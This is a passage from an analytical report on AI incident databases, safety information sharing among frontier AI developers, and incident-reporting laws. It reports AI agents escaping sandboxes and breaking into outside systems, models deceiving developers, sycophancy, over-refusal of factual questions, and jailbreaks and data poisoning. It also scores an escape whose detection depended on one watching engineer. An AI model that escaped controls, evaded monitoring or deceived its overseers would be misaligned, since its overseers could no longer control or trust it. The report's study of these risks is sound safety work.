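Sean McGregor, an AI researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping to do for AI what accident records had done for aviation. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and an editor decides whether to accept it. The database held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). Several reports can describe the same incident, and incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July.

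The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger because it is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then pick out events in which AI caused harm ("incidents") or plausibly could ("hazards"), summarize them, and fill in details such as the country and industry. These details follow the OECD's common reporting framework, a standard list of facts to record about an incident, published in February 2025 to make records from different countries comparable. The monitor held more than 17,000 incidents and hazards in September 2026.

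MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the incidents in the AI Incident Database so that policymakers can follow trends. It does not collect incidents itself.

AVID (the AI Vulnerability Database) and MITRE ATLAS focus on weaknesses rather than harms. AVID describes flaws in particular models and systems. ATLAS catalogues methods of attacking AI systems and is run by MITRE, the non-profit that also holds US airlines' pooled flight data. Developers can act on these entries more directly than on reports of harm, because each entry describes a way a system can fail or be attacked.

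| Collection | Main source of records | What one record describes | Who edits and classifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News stories that anyone can submit | An incident, with one or more reports | Human editors, helped by software |
| AIAAIC Repository | News stories | An incident or a public controversy | Human editors |
| OECD monitor | News stories gathered automatically | An incident or a hazard | Language models |
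| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database | An incident | Language models |
| AVID | Submissions and published research | A flaw in a model or system | Human editors |
| MITRE ATLAS | Real attacks and researchers' demonstrations | An attack method or a case study | MITRE staff and contributors |

### From news story to database entry

In December 2018, a can of bear repellent burst in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two news stories about the incident. According to one, an "automated machine" had punctured the can, one worker was in critical condition and 54 needed treatment. According to the other, a robot had punctured the can and 24 workers had gone to hospital. Editors of the AI Incident Database linked both stories to a single entry, Incident 2, titled "Warehouse robot ruptures can of bear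 spray and injures workers". Its description includes the 24 workers in hospital but not the 54 who needed treatment.

The next step is to classify the incident. MIT's tracker records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, whether the system was already in use, what kind of risk was involved, and how severe each of ten types of harm was. Most of this is easy to determine for Incident 2. Nobody meant to burst the can, the machine was in use, and people were hurt.

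None of this would help another warehouse company much. Its engineers would want to know why the can was in the machine's way, whether the machine could have detected it and what Amazon changed afterwards. An Amazon spokesperson told reporters only that the company learns from such incidents. The entry's description also leaves out what part AI played.

### Same incident, different labels

MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of how consistently experts classify incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified 10 incidents using the same reports and instructions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on risk level under the EU's AI Act.

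After the reviewers settled their differences, the researchers compared eight language models' answers with the agreed ones. Four models did worse than chance on the EU risk level. With rewritten instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the agreed answers on every classification at least as well as the two reviewers had originally matched each other. This result is encouraging for a pilot, but the researchers had refined the instructions on the same 10 incidents, and an agreement of 0.31 is a low standard to match. A chart showing a rise in "severe" incidents might look quite different if another reviewer or model classified them.

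The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* can also count a long-running story several times. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Two hazards dated September 12, 2026 both describe the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI calling for slower AI development. No AI system had failed in either case, or in a November record about Google's plan to launch satellites carrying AI chips.

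### What the news leaves out

Frontier AI developers find many of their most worrying problems during testing, but according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, only 2% of the incidents in MIT's tracker happened before the system's release. The public databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025), so they would not include Company A's escaped agent from the first section.

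The July 2026 escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic became public because the companies announced them, but the OECD's monitor contains little of what could be learned from them. One record, dated September 14 and located in Israel, mentions that the two companies' systems had escaped controls and reached real-world systems, but its summary doesn't explain how they got out.

Incident databases often record causes in little detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. The recorded cause was "distributional bias", which roughly means that the system had learned from skewed data. That could be true of almost any chatbot. Sidhu and colleagues describe work in which language models infer possible causes from incident reports, but a model can't recover a cause from a report if the journalist who covered the incident never learned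 it.

The databases also increasingly record people using working AI systems to deceive others, whereas they began with AI systems failing. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investor that works with US intelligence agencies, cites a 2021 analysis of 169 incidents in which 95% did not involve an attacker. About half of the incidents in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* are now intentional. The two definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the shift is fairly clearly due to tools that generate images, voices or video, which now account for around half of the tracker's reported incidents. Banks and police can learn from these incidents, but frontier developers can learn little from them about why safeguards break.

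McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would add their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he writes that this hasn't happened as he hoped, and he blames product liability. A frank account of how a product hurt someone could help an opposing lawyer in court. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements. This might well make each company's products safer, but its competitors wouldn't learn from the incidents.

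### Do developers learn from the databases?

There is little public evidence that AI developers change their products because of incident databases. The AI Incident Database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, according to McGregor's *Funding the AIID* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure changes to products. McGregor lists research, press coverage and groundwork for the OECD's reporting framework among the database's achievements. He also credits it with helping engineers build safer systems, but gives no example of a company that changed something because of an entry. Some companies may have done so without saying why.

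A database that depends on news stories and then on editors can't warn anyone in time if a failure recurs two days later. On March 22, 2026, a delivery robot made by Serve Robotics crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, reportedly because it failed to detect the glass. Two days later, a robot from another company, Coco, also crashed into a Chicago bus shelter. If the cause was the same, Serve's crash would have been an ideal lesson for Coco. But the database's editors added the two crashes at least five weeks later, in the batch that *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes.

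More time doesn't always help, though. The same batch has at least nine records about false citations or quotations in court cases, a failure that lawyers have known about since 2023. Those lawyers had warning, but they or their supervisors didn't check the documents.

McGregor hopes that companies selling compliance services will help pay for the database, and offers sponsors "direct input" into its development. The database needs the money, and the arrangement may be harmless. But these sponsors will know compliance departments better than engineers, and compliance departments mainly want incidents to cite in risk assessments, whereas engineers want to know what caused them.

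### Why more records don't mean more danger

The World Internet Conference counted about 2,700 records in the OECD's monitor for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. This growth could come from more use or more reporting rather than more harm per use, as *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains. Growth in pilots' reports to NASA is ambiguous in the same way.

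Suppose people use a chatbot 100 million times in a year, one use in a million causes harm, and journalists report a tenth of the cases. That makes 100 harms and 10 records. The next year, people use it 400 million times and only one use in two million causes harm, but journalists have become more interested and report a fifth of the cases. That makes 200 harms and 40 records. Records have quadrupled and harms have doubled, although each use is half as likely to cause harm.

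Editors' choices also affect which incidents a database includes. The AI Incident Database gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them were about Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, the editor, had noticed stories about fake election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. The search was worthwhile because most foreign media had ignored these incidents, but Kosovo's share of the new entries can't be read as its share of the world's AI harm.

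Records also vary in how much harm they represent. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the number of harmful conversations behind those records rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Three of the 2025 records described safety tests, and another three summarised many cases, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

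One remedy is to divide incidents by usage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by an AI insurance company, built an index of each. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents rose nearly fourfold and usage about 19-fold, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. The rate still fell in 44 of 45 versions of the analysis that left out one or two data sources.

This is some evidence that AI is getting safer per use, but the incident index combines news reports, lawsuits, banned accounts and removed content. Trout and colleagues suspect that journalists report a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would lower the ratio of incidents to use without making anyone safer. They also think the worst cases are getting worse even as the average improves.

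Self-driving cars are easier to judge because California requires companies to report both crashes and miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this data as a check on 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which were reported after an average delay of 170 days. The paper concluded that statistical methods alone couldn't determine the risk from such data, and recommended that panels of experts interpret it.

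Incident databases can also amplify the news stories they collect. In early 2026, a post on the database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The database had itself drawn on news stories. McGregor now lists the Guardian's coverage among the database's achievements.

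### How many incidents are missing?

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, works in principle for incidents. Suppose database A has 60 incidents, database B has 50, and 20 are in both. B has found 20 of A's 60, or one third. If B has also found one third of all incidents, its 50 imply a total of 150:

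60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The two databases together contain 90 different incidents, so about 60 would be missing from both.

The calculation assumes that an incident in A is no more likely than any other to be in B. This is false if both rely on the same newspapers. Suppose there are 300 incidents, 100 prominent and 200 obscure. Database A records half of the prominent ones and 5% of the obscure ones, or 50 + 10 = 60. Database B records 40% of the prominent ones and 5% of the obscure ones, or 40 + 10 = 50. If their selections are independent within each group, they will share about 20 prominent incidents and almost no obscure ones. The formula again gives about 150, half the true total.

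Poor matching has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If researchers fail to match five of the 20 shared incidents because the headlines differ, the estimate rises from 150 to 60 × 50 / 15 = 200. Neither estimate includes incidents that journalists have no chance of discovering.

A second source that doesn't depend on the news could show how much the press misses. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build one, a shared database that includes their customers' private data. But they doubt that developers will report embarrassing near misses to anyone unless the law requires it.

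### Disasters that have not happened yet

The databases contain no AI catastrophe on the scale that worries many safety researchers. Statisticians have a quick way to judge how reassuring that is, called the rule of three. If something hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its chance per trial is below about 3/*n*.

Suppose developers have released 300 models without a catastrophe. If each release had carried a 1% risk, the chance of no catastrophe in all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher risk would make that record even less likely, so 1%, or 3/300, is roughly the upper limit on the risk per release at 95% confidence. In general, the limit after *n* releases is the risk *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

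The true risk of catastrophe per release may be far below 1%. But if it were 1%, the next 100 releases would have a 63% chance of including at least one catastrophe. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million releases without a catastrophe, so a good record can't show that a technology with far fewer releases is that safe.

Even the 1% figure makes AI look safer than the evidence supports. The rule assumes that every trial carries the same risk, but each generation of models can do things the last could not. Hundreds of safe releases of weak models are little evidence that the first release of a much stronger one will be safe. Developers also copy each other's methods, so their releases aren't independent.

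The US nuclear regulator faced a similar problem, since reactor cores very rarely melt. In 1979 it started a programme that scores "precursors", events that could have led to a damaged core. Analysts calculate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail too, given what had already gone wrong, using a model of the plant and the known failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor's lid in 2002, which a list of meltdowns would have left out, scored about six in a thousand.

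Analysts could score Company A's escape in the same way. The agent had already reached the internet, so that step counts as certain. Suppose they estimate a 20% chance that nobody would notice before the agent reached an important outside system, a 5% chance that it would then do something damaging, and a 10% chance that the outside system's defences would fail. The score would be 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. If no engineer had been watching, the first figure would have been 100% and the score five times as high, which shows how much the company was relying on one attentive person.

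Risk scores for near misses can look more precise than they are. Nobody has decades of failure rates for AI safeguards, so two careful analysts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100. Safeguards may also fail together, because a model that can evade one company's monitoring may be good at defeating another's defences. Multiplying their failure rates would then underestimate the risk. Scores are still useful for deciding which near misses to examine first, if the same analysts apply the same assumptions. But scoring requires details that only the developer has, so it can't be done from a database of news stories.

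### How to measure whether a pool works

Counting reports wouldn't show whether a pool of safety knowledge works, as England's hospitals discovered. The part to measure is what happens after a report, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes among the seven main choices in designing a reporting system.

Suppose a pool sends 40 warnings to each of five companies, 200 in total. A month later, its staff ask each company whether each warning was relevant and new, whether anyone checked for the problem, and what the company did about it. Perhaps 80 of the 200 were irrelevant or already familiar. The companies checked 80 of the other 120, found a weakness in 20 cases and fixed 15. Those 15 fixes are the clearest benefit. The 40 relevant warnings that nobody checked are worth investigating, since they may have been too vague or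 gone to the wrong person.

Companies may give answers that make them look better than they are. Outside testers could check some of these answers, for example by trying a shared jailbreak on every member's model a month after the warning. They could also try it on non-members' models for comparison, but members might do better only because they were already more careful, a possibility the studies of Responsible Care also had to consider.

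A fairer comparison would copy the experiment on hacked websites, in which some owners got a warning and others didn't. Withholding a serious warning would be hard to justify. But when analysts have more minor warnings than they can send at once, they could randomly choose which companies get each one first, then see whether those companies fix the problem sooner. With only a handful of frontier developers, detecting a modest effect would require many warnings.

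## What do frontier AI developers tell each other about risks?

Six US companies have agreed to tell each other about jailbreaks, attacks and dangerous capabilities in AI models. They do this privately through the Frontier Model Forum, which reports that the exchange has made members' models safer. The Forum has not described any of these improvements, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies tell each other or what difference it makes. Outsiders can learn more from a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results.

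### The agreement between six companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's *Membership* page lists these six as its current members. The Forum was meant from the start to set up trusted ways of sharing information about AI risks, but its members did not announce an agreement to do so until March 2025. The Forum had spent the previous year working out with members' experts and lawyers what they could share. It also tried out briefings on findings that members had already published, including several jailbreaks from Anthropic, and made sure that researchers at the other companies heard about the findings.

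The agreement covers three kinds of information. The first is flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or make it malfunction, including jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in its training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or tamper with it. A member can tell the others who is attacking and how. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

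According to the Frontier Model Forum, members may use what they receive for nine purposes:

- detecting threats and gathering intelligence about attackers;
- developing models safely, for example by generating training examples that correct a known weakness;
- planning how to respond to incidents;
- designing safety and security tests;
- strengthening safeguards against known attacks;
- safety research;
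- writing internal safety policies and compliance procedures;
- monitoring for misuse and unauthorised access;
- finding and fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

This covers most of what a safety team does. The list is meant to rule out everything else, such as using a rival's test results to plan a product.

That limit is hard to enforce. Suppose Company A warns Company B that its unreleased model can talk a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure. B may use the warning to design a test for its own models. But B has also learned how far ahead A is, and B's managers can't forget that when they decide how quickly to train their next model. A will have considered this before deciding whether to send the warning.

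The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements allow candid exchange while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. It hasn't explained how they work or published the agreement. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress that all six members had joined the agreement and that it was voluntary (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A member can therefore presumably keep a finding to itself without anyone outside knowing.

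### What the members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum has also used its information-sharing agreement to produce material on dual-use prompts, which could come from a scientist or from someone planning harm. This material includes guidance on how models should respond and datasets for testing them.

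In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". This is easy to believe, at least for jailbreaks, because a company that receives a collection of them can try each one on its own model and fix the weaknesses it finds.

But neither update gives the number of warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them or how often a recipient acted on one. The Forum describes no failures, such as a warning that arrived too late, and mentions no outside evaluation. The February update gives examples under each of the three categories, but only of what members "may" share. The items it names as actually shared are flaws and safety methods, not threats or capabilities of concern. Members may have shared some of those too, but companies have the most commercial reason to hide new capabilities, so an example of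 one would have been reassuring.

The Forum has a good reason to keep some things secret, since a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but that doesn't explain why it publishes no totals. NASA publishes the number of reports and alerts in its aviation system every month, and prints extracts from the reports without identifying the pilots. The Forum's six members would be harder to keep anonymous, because an unusual flaw might point to one company. But the Forum could still publish how many warnings members sent in a year, how many led another member to change something, and a few old flaws that everyone has since fixed.

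Without figures, readers can't tell from the Frontier Model Forum's two updates whether its members exchanged hundreds of useful warnings or a few outdated jailbreaks. In May the Forum promised more lessons "over the coming months". Its *Publications* page, which runs to the end of July 2026, lists later briefs on AI agents and biology but no further report on information sharing.

Meserole's testimony suggests that knowledge has been slow to reach governments, which the Forum is also supposed to help inform. Meserole told Congress that the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos fit a long-standing trend and should not have been a surprise. But few policymakers knew of the trend, even though the companies had much of the evidence for it in their own test results.

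### Why experts still want more sharing

About a year after the Forum's members signed their agreement, experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues still ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among priorities for AI security. After conducting interviews, the researchers held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored a list of possible priorities. The researchers ranked these by average score for importance. Seven other experts judged how hard each would be to carry out. Sharing came sixth when the researchers ranked the priorities by cost-effectiveness, which takes into account importance, effort and how much others are already doing.

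So few people gave scores that inviting a slightly different group might have changed the order. Some of the researchers disclose that they also work for companies that sell security testing or tools for monitoring AI agents. They stand to gain more from the paper's recommendations on testing and auditing than from those on sharing, so this conflict of interest matters less here.

The high ranking suggests that the experts thought existing arrangements fell short. That may not be a criticism of the Forum, because the experts were asked about sharing between AI companies, other industries and government, a much broader group than the Forum's six firms. The survey was also about security, mainly protecting AI systems and dealing with AI-enabled attacks, so it is weaker evidence of how much experts value sharing other safety lessons, such as why a model deceived its developer during training.

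### Who is outside the Forum

Just Security, a law and policy publication, points out that the members do not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any startups or smaller companies. No foreign developers, such as France's Mistral or China's DeepSeek, are members either.

The Forum excludes small companies by design. Members must show that they have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, as well as a "proven commitment" to safety. The safety requirement should help the Forum avoid the problem that Responsible Care had in the chemical industry, where bad performers could join to borrow the good ones' reputation. But it gives up the main advantage of INPO, the nuclear industry's club, which was that every US operator joined, so a developer that has neglected safety can't learn from the Forum's members until it has improved.

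The Forum describes sharing among members as a first step, and argues that its members are working most directly on solutions to these risks. But a jailbreak found at Google may work just as well on a startup's model, and the startup has fewer people to find it. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it still described this as future work.

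In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, more than 30 companies joined a new group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, led by the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). The alliance aims to build open tools for defending against attacks. Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the Forum (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*). But unless the Forum's rules have changed, Microsoft can't pass on to the alliance what other Forum members tell it in confidence.

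### Do companies share more when their business is at risk?

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In adversarial distillation, an outsider sends a company's model a huge number of questions, in breach of the company's terms of service, and trains a competing model on the answers.

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The article relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and called the collaboration "rare".

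Sharing could help developers detect misuse that is spread across several companies. Suppose someone opens 1,000 accounts with each of three developers and divides their questions among them. To each developer, the accounts might look like 1,000 busy customers. If one developer notices that these accounts use the same payment service and ask oddly similar questions, it can tell the other two what to look for. They can then search their own records, much as banks do when one of them finds a malicious server.

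Distillation is partly a safety problem. The student picks up the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, so people could use the copy for attacks that the original would refuse to help with. Meserole told Congress that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would be ineffective unless someone also dealt with distillation. But distillation also threatens the companies' business, because a competitor gets much of the benefit of their research without paying for it.

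Copying is the only subject on which an outside news report describes particular companies warning each other through the Forum. This fits the record of Responsible Care's members, who seem to have done better on accidents, which hurt the companies themselves, than on pollution. A developer loses almost nothing by warning its rivals about a copier, and they may warn it in return. If it warns them about a dangerous capability, it reveals its own progress, and most of the benefit goes to the public.

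However, the companies have more reason to publicise their exchange on distillation than other exchanges. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee about competition with China, and Anthropic and Google published accounts of distillation. News that the three rivals were cooperating would have helped persuade Washington that the problem was serious. If the same companies were exchanging test results about biological weapons, they would have good reason to keep quiet. The Forum's agreement also covered such weapons a year before anyone reported the exchange on distillation, so commercial worries can't be the only reason for sharing.

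Developers probably share more readily when they themselves are at risk, but a single leaked example can't show how much more.

The companies may have limited their cooperation even on distillation. Just Security says antitrust fears deterred useful collaboration and blames them for the lack of a coordinated response, and Meserole asked for clearer legal guidance on the subject. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bloomberg's report, since the companies could be exchanging warning signs while avoiding joint action, such as agreeing to ban the same customers.

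### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. To make this possible, both relaxed some of the safeguards around their models, such as filters. They published their findings that August.

Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI also offered to the public, were more likely to help with clearly harmful requests in simulated conversations. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning that it flattered users or went along with their mistaken beliefs.

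OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's rules when a user tried to override them, but worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models declined far less often but made more mistakes.

Each company had designed its tests while working with its own models, and some tests may have suited one company's models better, so these results aren't a fair ranking of the two companies. The results are most credible where they were unfavorable to the company running the tests, as when Anthropic reported that a rival's models behaved at least as well as its own.

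In an exercise like this, a rival's tests can find problems that a company's own staff missed, whereas the Forum's agreement only lets a company share problems it knows about. The exercise is the closest that AI developers have come to INPO's inspections of nuclear plants, though there are large differences. OpenAI's staff did not go into Anthropic's offices, watch its engineers or examine its unreleased models. GPT-4o was already public when Anthropic tested it, so its users had been exposed to any problems Anthropic found.

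It's also unclear how much either company changed as a result. Both were already working on sycophancy and jailbreaks, so a later improvement could have happened anyway. Each company could test this better by listing which of the other's findings were new to it and reporting a few months later what it had done about each one.

OpenAI and Anthropic called the exercise a pilot, but they don't appear to have published a second round. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing could reduce catastrophic risks but that companies may avoid it for fear of antitrust trouble. Another, simpler explanation is that both companies released new models every few months, and carefully testing a competitor's models takes time from the people who would otherwise test their own.

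### Three rivals start talking

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company had been in contact with Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks. By his account, the contacts began before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced AI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver.

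Lehane did not describe any finding that one company had shared with another. At least some of the discussions were about a planned standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Agreeing on how to test models may be valuable, but it is different from telling a competitor about a recent failure.

Lehane cited airlines as a precedent for companies helping each other on safety. US airlines share a great deal, but their safety team includes the regulator, and a separate non-profit holds their flight data. The three AI companies plan to run their standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

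### The Paris Call's promise of shared alerts

On November 9, 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Macron said everyone involved had made commitments, including one to share alerts better after serious incidents.

In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signers say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and describe rapid alert systems as essential. But when describing what they will do, they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no deadline for sending an alert and doesn't specify who should receive one.

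The declaration is firmer about methods and test results. The signers "agree to publish" the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could include testing protocols and benchmarks. Companies are generally more willing to share methods than reports that their safeguards failed.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies that had signed by the end of the first day. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's version, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the ten companies, Japan's Sakana AI.

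Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Amazon and SpaceXAI aren't on either list. So only half of the Forum's members signed: Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Paris Call includes companies outside the Forum, such as Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face. Hugging Face has a particular interest in early warnings after July's break-in. The declaration could eventually let members and non-members warn each other, but someone would first have to build a channel for this. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

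The declaration does mention a broad range of events, including "AI control incidents" and other early signs of serious harm, whereas laws such as California's SB 53 mostly require a report only after somebody has been hurt. The escape of Company A's agent from its sandbox, which harmed no one, might well count. But Company A could sign the declaration, keep the escape secret, and not clearly break any promise.

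## Do laws that require incident reports spread the lessons?

There is little sign so far that these laws spread the lessons. California and the European Union require frontier AI developers to report certain serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027. But none of these laws requires officials to pass the lessons on to other developers. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, California officials concluded that their law didn't require a report, and other developers learned of the break-in from public announcements.

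### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires frontier developers to report certain incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. As Company A's case illustrated, these include loss of control that causes death or injury, and some deception by models before anybody is hurt. Developers must also report when somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorization and this causes death or injury, or when a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.

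A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. All of these events except deception must cause actual harm to require a report. The theft of a model's weights, for example, doesn't have to be reported unless it leads to death or injury.

Amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature.

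A developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if it believes there is an imminent threat of death or injury, according to CalMatters (2025). Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to give the cause.

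New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but gives developers only 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to health or property. The code also gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack or the theft of its weights, even if nobody is injured.

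| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Reportable event | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception by models | Same as California | Death, other serious harm, disrupted infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
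| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Modelled on California's rules | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
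| What officials publish | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | Yearly report | No duty to publish incident reports |
| Near misses | Only some deception by models | Same as California | Mostly not covered |
| Internal use of models | Covered | Broadly as in California | Covered in principle, unclear in practice |

Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish and follow safety frameworks.

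Internal use matters because a developer may run its most capable model for months before anyone outside the company can. About every three months, California's large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries are confidential, and they describe what a company thinks could go wrong rather than incidents that have happened.

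*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites legal research that finds the EU's AI Act covers internal use, with only narrow exceptions. But Ansari thinks that how the Act's duties would work once a model is running has not been worked out.

### Where a report goes

Suppose Company A has a reportable incident and sends California its short statement. The state may share the report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). That list does not include other developers. Company B also can't get the report through a public records request, because the law exempts such reports.

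From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. Of everything in the three laws, this comes closest to returning lessons to the industry, but there are so few developers that removing everything that might identify one of them could leave very little. If the report said only that "two developers lost control of a model", Company B would learn that this can happen but not what to check.

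Even that could be useful, as Anthropic's search of its own tests in July showed. But Anthropic heard the news at once, whereas a yearly summary might reach Company B eleven months after the incident.

### How many reports have officials received?

California doesn't appear to have published a figure. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said that no frontier company's models had met the law's thresholds when it passed. She added, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" (Mission Local). The definition is so narrow that a developer could comply fully without ever filing a report.

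The World Internet Conference compared 24 countries and looked for signs that their reporting laws were being used, which makes its comparison more useful than a list of laws. To count as having "relatively stable arrangements", a country needed an official channel for reporting AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and official records, published since 2024, showing that authorities had received, handled or reported specific incidents. About a quarter of the countries, or roughly six, met all three requirements.

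The comparison may miss systems that work in private. California keeps reports confidential, so it could handle one well without leaving a public trace. The researchers acknowledge that an arrangement could exist even if they found no evidence of it.

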